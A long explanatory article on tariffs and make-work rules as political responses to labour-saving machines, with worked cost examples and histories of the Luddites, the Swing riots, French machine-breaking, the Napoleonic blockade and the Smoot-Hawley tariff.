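# Tariffs and make-work rules as political responses to labour-saving technology

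## Labour-saving machines, tariffs and make-work: the basic ideas

A labour-saving technology is a machine or method that produces the same output in fewer hours of work. Displacement is the loss of a job or task to a machine. Workers who expect displacement have long asked governments for help. *Examining the "Lump of Labor" Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020), a teaching article from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that in 1589 Elizabeth I of England refused a patent to the inventor of a knitting machine because she feared for the knitters' jobs. Governments and unions have since turned to taxes on imports, rules that keep workers whom an employer no longer needs, and limits on the machines themselves. These measures keep some people in work but leave others worse off, and much of the debate is about how large the two groups are and whether the machines are adopted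 anyway.

### How total income can rise while workers lose

In an invented town, 100 knitters earn $600 a week each and make all the stockings that its 100,000 people buy. A machine that costs $12,000 a week to rent and run lets 40 knitters make the same number. The weekly cost of the stockings falls from $60,000 to $36,000. The $24,000 saved goes to buyers if competition forces prices down, and to the owner as profit if it does not.

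Whether the town as a whole gains depends on what the other 60 knitters earn in their new work. If they all find jobs at $600, the town is $24,000 a week richer and nobody has lost. If they can only find work at $400, they lose $12,000 a week together, and the town is still $12,000 ahead. Total income falls only if their new pay averages less than $200. If it averages between $200 and $600, the machine makes the town richer and the displaced knitters poorer as a group. The gainers could then compensate them in full and still come out ahead, but nothing in the market obliges them to.

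The English economist David Ricardo came to a gloomier view of machinery than most of his contemporaries. He had believed that landlords, capitalists and labourers would all gain from machinery because it made goods cheaper, but in his chapter on machinery he withdrew that opinion for labourers. He wrote that he had been wrong to suppose that a society's gross income rises whenever its net income does. Net income here means roughly rent and profit, while gross income is the whole product, including what labourers live on. His case matches the one in the invented town where the 60 knitters find no other work. The owner gains $24,000 a week, while the town's income falls by $12,000.

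### The lump of labour

The usual reply to fears about machines is that they rest on the fallacy that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does is lost to people. This reply is correct but incomplete. When stockings become cheaper, buyers have money left for other things, and somebody has to make those. The St. Louis Fed describes job losses in one industry as supporting growth in others.

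The name "lump of labour" comes from David Schloss's study of British wage systems, *Methods of Industrial Remuneration* (third edition, 1898). Schloss describes a dockyard worker who made washers on a boring machine and roughly doubled his output once his employer paid him by the piece. The man felt guilty: "I am taking away the work of another man." Schloss called the belief behind this guilt "the theory of the Lump of Labour", and he thought the objection to working at full stretch was the same as the objection to machinery. He argued that anyone who held the belief consistently would give up the steam plough for an iron one, the iron plough for a wooden one, and finally scratch the soil with his fingers.

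Schloss also described better reasons than the fallacy for workers to hold back, and these did not depend on any theory about the total amount of work. Unemployment among members drained a union's benefit fund and left more people desperate enough to accept less than the union rate, which pulled down wages for everyone. Employers also cut piece rates when they saw workers earning well.

Tom Walker argues in *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing* that economists generally attribute the assumption of a fixed amount of work to people who want shorter hours, without offering evidence that those people hold it. Schloss himself favoured an eight-hour day and treated that question separately from his fallacy. Walker also points to a case for shorter hours that does not assume a fixed amount of work. The British economist Sydney Chapman argued in 1909 that rested workers produce more per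 hour and that competing employers will set hours too long. Walker's history of the phrase is persuasive, but it does not support the cruder argument, which people do make, that every task a machine takes over is a permanently lost job.

Even a complete refutation of the lump of labour concerns only the number of jobs in an economy over a long period. A knitter of fifty may still not get back to her old wage, because the new jobs may open in another town and go to people of twenty. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician and designer of calculating engines, wrote in his 1832 book on machinery, reprinted by HackerNoon, that the new work often demands more skill at first, and that the people driven out of the old work do not always have it and suffer considerably in the interval. Küsters and Schneider propose that economists who write about technological unemployment always state the time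 span and the scale they mean. This would reduce much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists, since an optimistic claim about a nation over fifty years and a pessimistic claim about one trade over five years can both be true.

Modern evidence supports the distinction. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, reviews research on the digital technologies of recent decades and finds clear winners and losers, with stagnant wages and shrinking employment shares for many workers in routine, middle-skill jobs. His own survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India suggests that workers who lose their jobs lose more than wages. Most respondents said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth of workers would stay even if offered 120% of it. The offer was hypothetical, and people might choose differently if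 it were real. Still, the answers give one reason why workers may ask to keep their jobs when a government offers them cash.

### The instruments

Protectionism is policy that shields domestic producers from imports. Its main tools are the tariff, a tax on imported goods, and the quota, a limit on their quantity. Neither directly restricts the use of labour-saving machines. A tariff can offset job losses from machines only by enlarging the market for domestic producers, who may then employ more people than they otherwise would.

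A make-work rule is a law or contract that requires an employer to use more labour than the job needs, for example by setting a minimum crew or having workers redo a task by hand. Two gentler arrangements, attrition and buyouts, often accompany or replace such rules. Attrition means cutting jobs by not replacing people who retire or leave, without dismissing anyone. A buyout gives workers payment or guaranteed employment in return for accepting a new technology. In the stocking town, paying $200 a week to each displaced knitter who now earns $400 would cost $12,000 a week, half of what the machine saves.

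### What a saved job costs

Critics of a tariff often quote its cost per job saved, which is the policy's annual cost divided by the number of jobs it keeps. The figure depends heavily on whose costs it includes.

Suppose, in another invented case, that people in a country buy 2.1 million bicycles a year at the world price of $500, and domestic factories make 600,000 of them. The government then puts a $50 tariff on each imported bicycle. Foreign sellers do not lower their prices, so every bicycle in the country now costs $550. Buyers cut their purchases to 2 million, domestic output rises to 800,000, imports fall to 1.2 million, and the factories keep 500 workers they would otherwise have dismissed.

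Buyers pay $50 more for each of 2 million bicycles, which is $100 million. Another 100,000 bicycles go unbought by people who valued them at between $500 and $550. These people each miss out on an average gain of $25, or $2.5 million in all. The total loss of $102.5 million divides as follows.

| Where the buyers' loss goes | Calculation | Amount a year |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit for domestic makers | $50 on 600,000 bicycles, plus an average of $25 on 200,000 more | $35 million |
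| Tax revenue | $50 on 1.2 million imports | $60 million |
| Waste in production | an average of $25 on 200,000 bicycles that cost more to make at home than to import | $5 million |
| Waste in consumption | an average of $25 on 100,000 purchases not made | $2.5 million |

Profit and tax revenue are transfers from one group to another. Only the last two rows, which total $7.5 million, are losses to the economy as a whole. Each job saved therefore costs buyers $205,000 a year, but costs the whole economy $15,000. Both figures are correct, though an opponent of the tariff will quote the first and a supporter the second.

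The smaller figure also depends on the 500 workers being able to earn the same elsewhere. If they would otherwise be idle, the country gives up less by employing them than the factories pay in wages, and the waste is smaller. But bicycle shops that sell fewer bicycles may dismiss staff, and other countries may retaliate against exports, so the net number of jobs saved may be below 500. A quota of 1.2 million imports would raise the price by the same $50, but the $60 million would go to whoever held the import licences. If those were foreign sellers, the country's loss would be $67.5 million, or $135,000 a job.

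### Why the smaller group wins

A policy that takes $102.5 million from buyers to keep 500 jobs can often succeed in a democracy. The American economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A tariff benefits every producer in the industry, including those who did nothing to get it, so each is tempted to let the others pay for the lobbying. Someone who acts alone in a group of ten equal members gets a tenth of the benefit, but in a group of a million the share is a millionth, and nobody acts.

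If four firms make the country's bicycles, the tariff is worth almost $9 million a year to each of them, so any one could profit from paying for a lobbying campaign by itself. Each of the 2 million buyers loses about $50, too little to justify the effort of writing a serious letter to a legislator. Olson took his evidence from American trade associations, citing a count of 421 in the metal products industry, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. The advantage is limited to small groups. Olson did not think that business as a whole dominated politics, because it is a large group and faces the same difficulty as the buyers.

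The theory fits workers less well than firms. Workers' losses may be large, but there are usually too many workers to organise voluntarily, and Olson thought large groups organise only with selective incentives, which reward or penalise individuals according to whether they contribute. For unions these included the closed shop, which makes membership a condition of employment, and the picket line. In his dictionary of economics entry *collective action*, Olson (2008) adds that the unemployed have neither, since they have no job to make conditional on membership and no workplace at which to gather. Pressure for protection should therefore come mainly from people who still hold the threatened jobs, and what they win should suit them better than it suits those already displaced. The theory leaves out voters who support tariffs without belonging to any organisation. Researchers study these voters'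 motives with surveys and with measures of automation exposure, meaning how far a person's or region's jobs are the kind machines are replacing.

### Featherbedding in law

Critics call the make-work rules that unions win "featherbedding". The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which restricted what American unions could do, gave the charge a legal definition. That definition turned out to be very narrow, and the U.S. Supreme Court recounted how it became so in *American Newspaper Publishers Association v. National Labor Relations Board* (1953).

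The House of Representatives had passed a broad ban on demands that an employer take on more people than the work reasonably required, fees for using a machine, and restrictions meant to limit a machine's use. The Senate's negotiators refused it. Senator Robert Taft, the Act's co-sponsor, disliked featherbedding but thought it unworkable to let a board or court decide that "so many men are all right, and so many men are too many". The clause that survived, Section 8(b)(6), forbids unions to exact money from an employer "for services which are not performed or not to be performed".

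Newspaper publishers tested the clause against "bogus" type. After the linotype, a typesetting machine, arrived in 1890, an advertisement set once could be pressed into a cardboard mould, or mat. Other newspapers could cast their own printing plates from copies of the mat at almost no cost, so their printers lost the work of setting the advertisement. The printers' union, the International Typographical Union, won agreements under which its members set the same advertisement again in slack hours, at regular pay. Newspapers hardly ever used this bogus type, and the printers melted it down. The work took 2 to 5% of their time, and cost over $5,000 a year at the Rochester *Democrat & Chronicle* and about $150,000 at the *New York Times*. Some publishers had reason to like the rule, because when a newspaper had paid to set the original, its competitors then had a similar cost.

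The Court ruled for the union, by six votes to three according to Time. The majority reasoned that the publishers were paying for work the printers had done, and that whether the work was worth anything was a matter for bargaining. Justice Tom Clark argued in dissent that "the more wasteful the practice the less effectual the statute" became, since publishers could lawfully pay printers to waste labour and metal but not to stay at home.

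A companion case that the U.S. Supreme Court decided the same day supports his view. Between 1940 and 1947 a theatre had paid its local musicians whenever a travelling band appeared, though the locals played nothing. After the Act passed, according to the opinion on FindLaw, the union asked the theatre to hire a pit orchestra for overtures, intermissions and "chasers", the music that plays while the audience leaves. The Court found that lawful, because the musicians were offering to play. In effect, the law had led the union to replace a demand for pay without work with a demand for unwanted work. The NLRB, which enforces the Act, takes the same view today in *"Featherbedding" (Section 8(b)(6))*, which states that the clause does not outlaw pay for unneeded work that somebody actually performs.

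### Three possible effects on automation

Policies of this kind can change the pace of mechanisation in different directions, and the name of the policy does not settle which.

Employers may install fewer machines, either because a ban forbids them or because a crew rule can remove the saving. If the stocking owner must keep all 100 knitters, a machine that costs $12,000 a week saves nothing, so the owner will not rent it. Olson thought that organised groups had this effect on whole countries, because they decide slowly and defend what they have. Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) summarises the claim in his 1982 book that such coalitions slow a society's adoption of new technologies and so its growth. Olson used it to explain why Germany and Japan, where war and defeat had destroyed the old organisations, grew so fast afterwards while Britain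 lagged. This evidence is weak because it covers only a few countries, which differed in many other ways, and it cannot show that a particular rule delayed a particular machine.

Alternatively, employers may adopt the machines and keep the surplus workers. Bogus type is an example. Newspapers kept using mats, and the union's rule added a cost afterwards. Employers accept this arrangement when the machine's other advantages, such as speed or volume, cover the cost of the idle or duplicated labour. If the contract also provides for attrition, the surplus shrinks as people retire.

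The third possibility is that protection speeds up mechanisation. If a robot welding line costs the bicycle makers $21 million a year and saves them $30 a bicycle, it saves $18 million at 600,000 bicycles, so they don't buy it. At the 800,000 they make behind the tariff, it saves $24 million, so they do. If the robots then replace 300 of the 500 workers whose jobs the tariff kept, buyers still lose $102.5 million a year, and their cost per remaining job rises from $205,000 to $512,500. A make-work rule can have the same effect when it makes workers so expensive that an employer looks for a machine that needs no crew.

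## Textile and threshing machines in Britain and France, 1770s to 1830s

Several old laws still favoured English textile workers in the late eighteenth century. A statute of 1563 let justices of the peace fix wages every year. Other Tudor acts barred untrained workers from much of the woollen trade, and one banned the gig mill, a machine that raised the nap on cloth ready for shearing. Many employers ignored these laws. The workers asked Parliament to enforce them or pass similar new ones, and some of the worst attacks on machines came after Parliament refused.

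The framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, described in Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, are an early case. They made stockings on a hand-worked frame invented nearly two centuries earlier. In 1776 and 1777 they formed an association, then backed a bill to regulate their wages and the use of apprentices. When the bill failed, a crowd sacked the houses of Samuel Need, a hosier who had given evidence against it, and broke some 300 of his frames. The knitters objected to employers who filled their workshops with cheap, untrained labour, not to the frame itself.

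The shearmen, who finished woollen cloth by hand, had more reason to fear the machines, because the gig mill and the shearing frame did their work. When clothiers in Wiltshire installed gig mills in 1802, the shearmen went on strike, and mills and farm buildings were burned. The shearmen also tried and failed to have the courts treat the machines as a nuisance. Meanwhile, a society of 3,000 Gloucestershire weavers asked Parliament to extend the apprenticeship rule to the big loomshops. In 1809 Parliament instead repealed that rule and the other old woollen regulations, including the ban on gig mills.

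The cotton weavers of Lancashire wanted a minimum wage. Griffin mentions a petition with supposedly more than 130,000 signatures and a parliamentary committee of 1808 that gave the weavers no substantial help. Soldiers shot two weavers dead at mass meetings in Manchester. A strike then won a 20% rise, but employers cut wages again when trade slowed in late 1810. By 1814 Parliament had abolished the officials' power to fix wages and the apprenticeship rules in other trades.

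### The Luddite attacks and the government's answer

The Luddites took their name from Ned Ludd, an apprentice said to have smashed a stocking frame in Leicester. Their movement began in the villages around Nottingham in February 1811. At first, knitters slipped into workshops at Arnold, took the jack-wires out of the frames without breaking anything, and left the wires in churches as leverage for better terms. They wanted higher piece rates, payment in cash instead of goods, properly apprenticed workers, and an end to "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn from pieces of wide cloth instead of knitted to shape. On 11 March, after magistrates had dispersed a protest in Nottingham, knitters returned to Arnold and destroyed about 60 frames.

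That November a crowd attacked a hosier's house at Bulwell, and one of the attackers was shot dead. The crowd smashed every wide frame, which made cut-ups and let employers hire women at lower wages, but left the standard frames alone. Griffin accepts the historian Eric Hobsbawm's description of much machine-breaking as "collective bargaining by riot". The description fits Nottinghamshire, but it fits less well in Yorkshire, where the cloth finishers of 1812 attacked the shearing frames that replaced them.

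Luddites in the Midlands destroyed about 1,000 of some 25,000 frames, according to Horn's *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (2005). Horn values the destroyed frames at £6,000 to £10,000 and the total damage from the first outbreaks in the Midlands, Yorkshire and Lancashire at perhaps £100,000. Early in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death; the maximum penalty had been fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had when he began his campaign in Spain and Portugal in 1808. Courts hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812 and 1813.

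The death penalty did not stop the Midlands attacks, which continued into March. Nottingham hosiers also agreed more than once to raise piece rates, though some then failed to pay the higher rates. Griffin judges, however, that repression eventually ended organised machine-breaking in the cloth trades.

Horn and Griffin both give examples of attacks that delayed a machine's use in a district, for widely varying lengths of time.

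| Machine and place | Date of the attacks | What happened to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Small spinning jennies, Lancashire | 1768 to 1769 | Workers soon accepted them |
| Spinning jennies, Somerset | 1776 and 1781 | No widespread use until the late 1780s |
| Mechanised spinning, Leicester | 1787 | Apparently kept out for a generation |
| Gig mills, Wiltshire | 1799 to 1802 | Did not return until after 1815 |
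| Shearing frames, Yorkshire | 1812 | Kept out only briefly |

The jenny, which spun several threads at once, met resistance in both Lancashire and Somerset. Griffin attributes its quick acceptance in Lancashire to the growth of the cotton industry, which provided other work for displaced spinners. The woollen towns of the West Country had no such boom, and workers there held the machines off for longer while the region lost trade to Yorkshire. Horn describes the West Country as already becoming marginal in an industry that cotton was displacing, so the machine-breakers alone do not explain its decline. Even so, a local delay could protect workers only until customers bought their cloth elsewhere.

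### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

Farm labourers had a stronger form of the same complaint. In the early 1800s, English labourers still did much of the threshing by hand in winter, beating the grain out of the harvested corn with a wooden flail. This work provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, according to *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020). A horse-driven threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-driven one about tenfold. The machines were in general use in the Scottish Lowlands by the end of the Napoleonic Wars, as Collins notes in *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880*, and in England they spread faster after 1810.

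On 24 August 1830 just over twenty men broke a threshing machine near Elham in Kent. They had warned local farmers beforehand, and some of the farmers had stopped using theirs. The magistrates, afraid of reprisals, sentenced the men to four days in gaol, though the law allowed seven years' transportation. Labourers elsewhere took the sentence as vindication. More than 3,000 incidents, many of them arson, followed across 45 counties, and farmers received threatening letters signed "Swing". The rioters demanded higher wages and more generous poor relief as well as the removal of machines.

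Historians had long disagreed about how much the machines contributed to the riots compared with bad harvests, poor relief and the enclosure of common land. Caprettini and Voth studied the question using data on 9,674 parishes. They identified machines from official surveys of agriculture and from advertisements in 60 regional newspapers between 1800 and July 1830, such as those for the sale of a farm with a thresher. They identified riots from a database built from court records and newspapers. Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of those with one.

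That comparison could be misleading. Farmers who expected trouble may have decided against buying a machine, which would hide part of the effect, and some other feature of a parish might have attracted both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type, which influenced whether farmers owned a thresher but had nothing to do with the labourers' mood. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and wheat was hard to grow on heavy British clay, so farmers grew more of it on lighter land. Parishes with light soil had more machines, but before 1830 they had no more unrest than parishes with heavy soil. The two groups were also similar in population density, occupations and spending on the poor.

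With other characteristics held constant, a parish entirely on clay had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than one with no clay. Dividing the difference in riots by the difference in machines gives the main estimate of 6.4 riots for each extra machine.

That figure is too high to take literally, because so few of the machines appeared in newspaper advertisements. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in an advertisement for one. If the same share of machines was advertised everywhere, there were about nine machines for every one in the data, and the effect falls to roughly 0.7 riots per machine. That is still large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

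The method also assumes that soil affected riots only through the machines. Wheat parishes may have differed in other ways, for instance in how many harvest workers had no work in winter. In the working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines*, Voth and Caprettini (2017) calculated that these differences would have to account for about three-quarters of the soil's effect before their result lost statistical significance.

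The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from a manufacturing town as in those near one. Caprettini and Voth treat this result as only suggestive, because they could not use the soil method on the smaller groups of parishes. But it fits what happened to the Lancashire spinners, since people who could find other work had less reason to fight the machines.

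### Whether the threshing machines stayed away

The government eventually put the riots down with troops and special courts. Griffin cites totals of 19 people executed, 644 sentenced to prison and 505 transported. Many employers had raised wages during the riots, and some soon cut them again. Hobsbawm nevertheless thought the labourers were the most successful machine-breakers of all, because the threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale".

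Historians agree that the return of threshing machines was delayed, but they differ over how long. Horn writes that across most of southern England the machines did not return in similar numbers for at least a generation. Griffin says that in many districts they were not in general use again until the start of the 1840s, and that farmers who tried to replace them risked arson. Collins says they spread faster from 1835.

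In their working paper, Voth and Caprettini tried to measure the delay. They counted advertisements for threshing and mowing machines in eight years between 1832 and 1853, and compared parishes by their distance from the nearest machine that rioters had broken. A parish at the average distance from a riot adopted 42% more machines than a parish where rioters had struck. It also had a third more inventors with patents in the ten years after the riots. Both results held when they allowed for earlier adoption and earlier patenting. Their 2020 article omits both results.

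The 42% is weaker evidence than the soil estimate, because the rioters did not choose their targets at random. They struck where many men were idle in winter, and farmers with plenty of cheap labour nearby had little reason to buy a machine. Collins gives weight to both the riots and the cheap labour. After 1830 many farmers laid their machines aside to placate the labourers, some on their landlords' orders. The machines spread later as farms needed more labour and, after 1850, as workers left the countryside.

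The poor law gave farmers another reason to keep threshing by hand. Each parish had to support its own unemployed, largely at the farmers' expense, so a farmer who dismissed his threshers still paid part of their keep. Some parish authorities paid farmers to use the flail, in effect subsidising make-work. After a new law in 1834 restricted relief outside the workhouse, employers often found it cheaper to keep a man on than to maintain him and his family there. Many farmers adopted machines in stages, threshing their wheat by machine while still using the flail for barley. The riots seem to have given labourers some more years of winter work, but where labour was abundant, the machines would probably have spread sooner without the poor law.

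### Machine-breaking in revolutionary France

Before the late 1780s, French workers had broken far fewer machines than English workers had, and the royal government promoted English methods. This changed with the Revolution. On 14 July 1789, the day Parisians stormed the Bastille, several hundred woollen workers crossed the Seine into the manufacturing suburbs of Rouen, in Normandy, and burned the textile machines they found. By October, crowds in and around the city had destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies, including some that belonged to the city's bureau for encouraging industry.

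Horn argues that these attacks did more lasting damage than anything the Luddites did, because French employers and officials could not count on the state to protect them. In September 1789, in the metalworking centre of Saint-Étienne, a crowd of fork-makers gathered outside the workshop of Jacques Sauvade, who had set up a water-powered mill to roll metal and stamp out tableware. Sauvade gave the mayor two essential cylinders as a pledge that he would stop, but the crowd wrecked the mill anyway, and troops arrived too late. After two years of asking for compensation, he received 1,500 of the 5,000 livres he had invested. He moved his fork-making to eastern France, where it flourished well into the next century. The trade died out in Saint-Étienne.

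Troyes, a textile town in Champagne, went further and banned mechanised spinning. In a food riot on 9 September a crowd murdered the mayor, whom placards had accused of favouring machines. The town's rulers imposed the ban the next day, although it put at least 800 people out of work. Several firms quietly dropped plans to buy English-style spinning machines and turned to linen, which needed none, or to fine cottons woven by hand. In 1791 hundreds of women spinners stopped an attempt to bring in jennies. Substantial investment in machinery did not resume until Napoleon's Consulate, which began in 1799.

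Some historians doubt that the workers caused the delay. Charles Ballot, who wrote the older standard work on French mechanisation, concluded that their hostility was no serious obstacle. Later attacks met severe repression, and a decree of 1791 compensated the victims. Horn answers with evidence from Troyes, Normandy and Amiens, where officials in 1792 favoured limiting the number of machines. Some of this evidence comes from interested parties. The Troyes manufacturers blamed the crowd in a petition for public money, and had reason to prefer that explanation to any fault of their own. But the ban and the cancelled orders are on record, and Horn shows that the town's firms changed products while English competitors were pulling ahead.

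### The blockade and French cotton spinning

In 1806 Napoleon declared a blockade meant to ruin British trade. Smugglers still brought British yarn to the Continent, but by longer routes, largely through southern Europe instead of across the Channel. The yarn became much harder to get in northern France, while conditions in the south changed much less. Because this difference arose from the war and not from how good each region was at spinning, Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, could treat it as a rare natural experiment in how protection from imports affects mechanisation.

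Réka Juhász compared the growth of mechanised cotton-spinning capacity across regions of the French Empire during the Napoleonic Wars of 1803 to 1815. Regions that the blockade protected more from British trade added more capacity. Regions left with more capacity after the wars had more mechanised spinning in the long run. They also had higher industrial value added per head up to the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

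France also kept out most British cotton goods after the peace, so the fact that its mills survived at home proves little about their efficiency. Exports are a better test. A 2014 version of the paper, excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*, reported that French exports of cotton goods rose substantially after the wars. Firms in regions with more post-war capacity were also more productive thirty years later. Juhász (2014) also found that as late as 1850 France and Belgium, both inside the wartime empire, had larger cotton-spinning industries than the Continental countries that had not been protected.

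Here protection speeded up mechanisation by giving French mills the market that British mills had supplied. It did not bring back hand spinning. Horn lists smuggling, the shortage of raw materials and the course of the war among the things that held back French mechanisation in these years. Juhász's regional comparison is compatible with his account, because it shows that protected regions did better than exposed ones but cannot show whether the empire as a whole would have built more mills in peacetime. French buyers also paid for the new mills through higher yarn and cloth prices.

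Juhász discourages using her findings to justify American tariffs today. In an interview with the American Economic Association (2017), she said that the argument works only for countries behind the technological frontier, which have not yet had a chance to learn the leaders' methods. French spinners were in that position in 1806, when British spinners were already using better machines.

### Did Britain industrialise because its government backed the machines?

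The economic historian Joel Mokyr and the economist Carl Benedikt Frey both argue that the British government's attitude to machines was an important reason the Industrial Revolution happened in Britain. Frey sets out the argument at length in *The Technology Trap* (2019). For centuries rulers had seen labour-saving machines mainly as a danger, since displaced craftsmen might riot and the rulers gained little. The standard example is Elizabeth I's refusal to grant a patent for the knitting machine. By the late eighteenth century British manufacturers and merchants had political influence, and the government feared losing trade and military power to its rivals more than it feared rioters. It therefore sent soldiers to defend the machines, which allowed inventors and investors to go ahead.

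The repeal of 1809, the Frame-Breaking Act and the 12,000 troops support this view. Horn agrees that the state was decisive. He counts more than 60 acts against workers' collective action between 1793 and 1820, and 155 barracks built in industrial districts between 1792 and 1815. But he criticises Mokyr and the historian David Landes for writing as if workers never had a chance of slowing the machines, when workers in Leicester and Wiltshire did so for years.

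The comparison with France also complicates the argument about political will. The French government had backed the machines before 1789 too, with money and recruited English experts, but it lost the power to protect them in the Revolution. Horn therefore attributes the difference to the absence of a real revolutionary threat in Britain, which let the government repress workers without risking its own survival. According to a 2012 review of his book *The Path Not Taken*, Horn also argues that machine-breaking drew the French state into intervening in industry, and that France then industrialised along a different path whose success historians have underrated. If he is right, weak protection for machine owners changed how France industrialised more than whether it did.

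British authorities were also less united than the thesis implies. Horn notes that in the eighteenth century local officials often made innovating employers respect custom, and that part of the elite and many small producers wanted to keep the old protections. In 1830 some magistrates and landlords persuaded farmers to give up their threshing machines. The timing also fits the thesis poorly, because the jenny was established in Lancashire decades before the government sent an army against the Luddites, and the growth of other work there did much to reconcile people to it. The threshing machine is the hardest case for the thesis, because the government punished the Swing rioters more heavily than it had the Luddites, yet farmers in many southern districts still did without the machine for a decade.

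## The Smoot-Hawley tariff and limits on machinery in the United States, 1929 to 1935

The New Republic's *Essay Labor Response to Machines 1927* (1927) reported that the American Federation of Labor (AFL), the main national body of unions, had officially dropped its opposition to new machinery and wanted wages to rise with output instead. But the country had no widespread unemployment insurance and no general system of job exchanges, which the magazine considered a just grievance for workers. Congress later passed a sweeping increase in tariffs. In 1933 the AFL wanted a legal limit on the working week, and cotton mill owners wanted a legal limit on the hours their own machines could run.

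### The fear of technological unemployment

The phrase "technological unemployment" came into frequent use in the 1920s and the Depression, according to a count of phrases in English-language books in Küsters and Schneider's *What is Technological Unemployment* (2025). The figures behind the fear of such unemployment came mostly from factories, where electric motors were replacing steam power and mass production was spreading. According to testimony in *Unemployment in the United States*, the record of a Senate hearing, factories raised output from 1899 to 1919 largely by hiring more people. From 1919 to 1929 they raised it by 42% while employing 585,000 fewer wage earners, a fall of 7%. Output per worker grew by 11% in the first period and 52% in the second.

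According to the testimony, service industries were hiring, but the new jobs were too few to make up for the loss. The testimony somewhat exaggerates the loss because it counts from just after the First World War, when factory employment was unusually high. The AFL also reported that 9% of union members were out of work in June 1929, when industrial output reached a record.

Many farmers had expanded during the First World War, when prices were high, and tractors were now replacing horses and freeing the land that had grown the horses' feed. American farms produced more than they could sell at a good price and never fully recovered from the slump of 1920 and 1921.

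### Why Congress passed the tariff

The Tariff Act of June 1930 is usually called Smoot-Hawley, after Senator Reed Smoot and Representative Willis Hawley, who steered it through Congress. It raised duties on a wide range of farm and factory goods, eight years after another steep increase. Economic historians disagree about whom it was meant to help.

Douglas Irwin's *Peddling Protectionism* (2011) begins with farmers, who had wanted a federal agency to buy surplus crops and sell them abroad at a loss. President Calvin Coolidge twice vetoed the plan. Farmers had also wanted lower duties on the manufactured goods they bought, but the Republican leadership refused. In the 1928 election, the party instead offered higher duties on farm imports. Once Congress began revising the tariff law, members traded votes for duties on their own districts' products, a practice known as log-rolling. Roger Lowenstein's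 review of the book gives steel in Pennsylvania and glass in New Jersey as examples. The gains were concentrated while everybody paid higher prices, an imbalance that Mancur Olson later described.

In Hanes and Wolcott's *Research in Economic History* (2017), Bernard Beaudreau argues that helping farmers was a pretext for the tariff. He says that mechanised factories in the East could make more than Americans were buying, and that their owners wanted the home market to themselves. More sales would also spread the cost of the new machines over more goods. In his account, Republican leaders planned a general increase from the start and added farm duties to prevent a rural revolt. The farm duties did little for most grain growers. Congress raised the duty on corn from 15 to 25 cents, for example, although imports equalled only 0.05% of the American crop.

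Some of the people Beaudreau quotes connected machines and tariffs directly. In March 1928 Smoot blamed unemployment on imports and on oversupply, which he said mass production had helped cause. That June the Secretary of Labor, James Davis, said that mechanisation had displaced many veteran workers and that high wages depended on a high tariff. When the House held hearings in early 1929, most of the large basic industries asking for protection admitted to excess capacity, which was 25% in some cases.

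These statements show that politicians and manufacturers made the argument, but they are weaker evidence that the argument caused the tariff. Firms asking for protection had reason to exaggerate their difficulties. When cement makers complained of Belgian competition, importers replied that American mills had increased their yearly shipments by 57.8 million barrels since 1922, while imports had grown by 0.6 million. Republicans had also favoured high tariffs for decades, whether or not factories were idle. Nor does the bill appear to have been written for industry from the start. When the House produced it in May 1929, Joseph Grundy, the Pennsylvania manufacturers' leader and the most active lobbyist for higher duties, complained that it contained too few increases for industry.

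Studies of the votes in Congress do not settle the matter either. Two studies from 1994, which Beaudreau cites, found no sign that farm or light-industry interests explained the voting, which suits his view of the Act as a party measure. Irwin and Randall Kroszner's *Log-Rolling and Economic Interests in the Passage of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff* examines Senate votes on particular goods instead of the final bill. It finds that producers in a senator's state influenced his vote, and that senators with unrelated interests formed coalitions to raise each other's duties. Party loyalty on the final vote could therefore conceal earlier bargains. But votes cast in 1929 and 1930 cannot explain why the party chose a tariff increase in June 1928.

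Beaudreau's case would be stronger if private papers showed that the platform's drafters planned a general tariff increase before they turned to the farmers, or if there were proof that the industries with the most idle machinery won the largest increases. Papers showing that the farm duties came first and that manufacturers then added their own requests would favour Irwin. A *New York Times* report from the eve of the 1928 convention, which Beaudreau reprints, supports something between the two accounts. It describes manufacturers as willing to support farm duties if the party also considered industrial duties favourably.

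The bill also nearly failed. In the summer of 1929 thirteen Republican senators, led by William Borah of Idaho, joined the Democrats and began cutting duties on manufactures. Beaudreau himself notes that their opposition weakened only after the stock market crash, as unemployment rose. Congress passed the Act more because of the slump than because of the new machinery.

### The tariff's effect and the Depression's

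The average duty on taxed imports rose from 44.4% of their value in 1930 to 59% in 1932, and trade fell by roughly 40%. Much of this would have happened without the Act, because incomes were collapsing and Americans were buying less. Falling prices also raised the rates, because Congress had set most duties as fixed dollar amounts. A 10-cent duty is 40% of the price of a 25-cent article, but 50% once the price drops to 20 cents. A Cato Institute review of Irwin's book reports his estimate that the Act reduced imports by only about 0.2% of GDP.

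In *The Price of Protection*, Mitchener and Pedemonte (2026) separated the tariff's effect on imports from the Depression's by comparing goods that faced higher duties from June 1930 with goods that did not. They collected monthly prices and quantities for 88 categories that made up 60% of American imports. Each percentage point added to a duty reduced imports of the affected goods by about 4% relative to the rest. The Depression might have hit the two groups differently, but the effect was larger when Mitchener and Pedemonte compared goods within the same sector.

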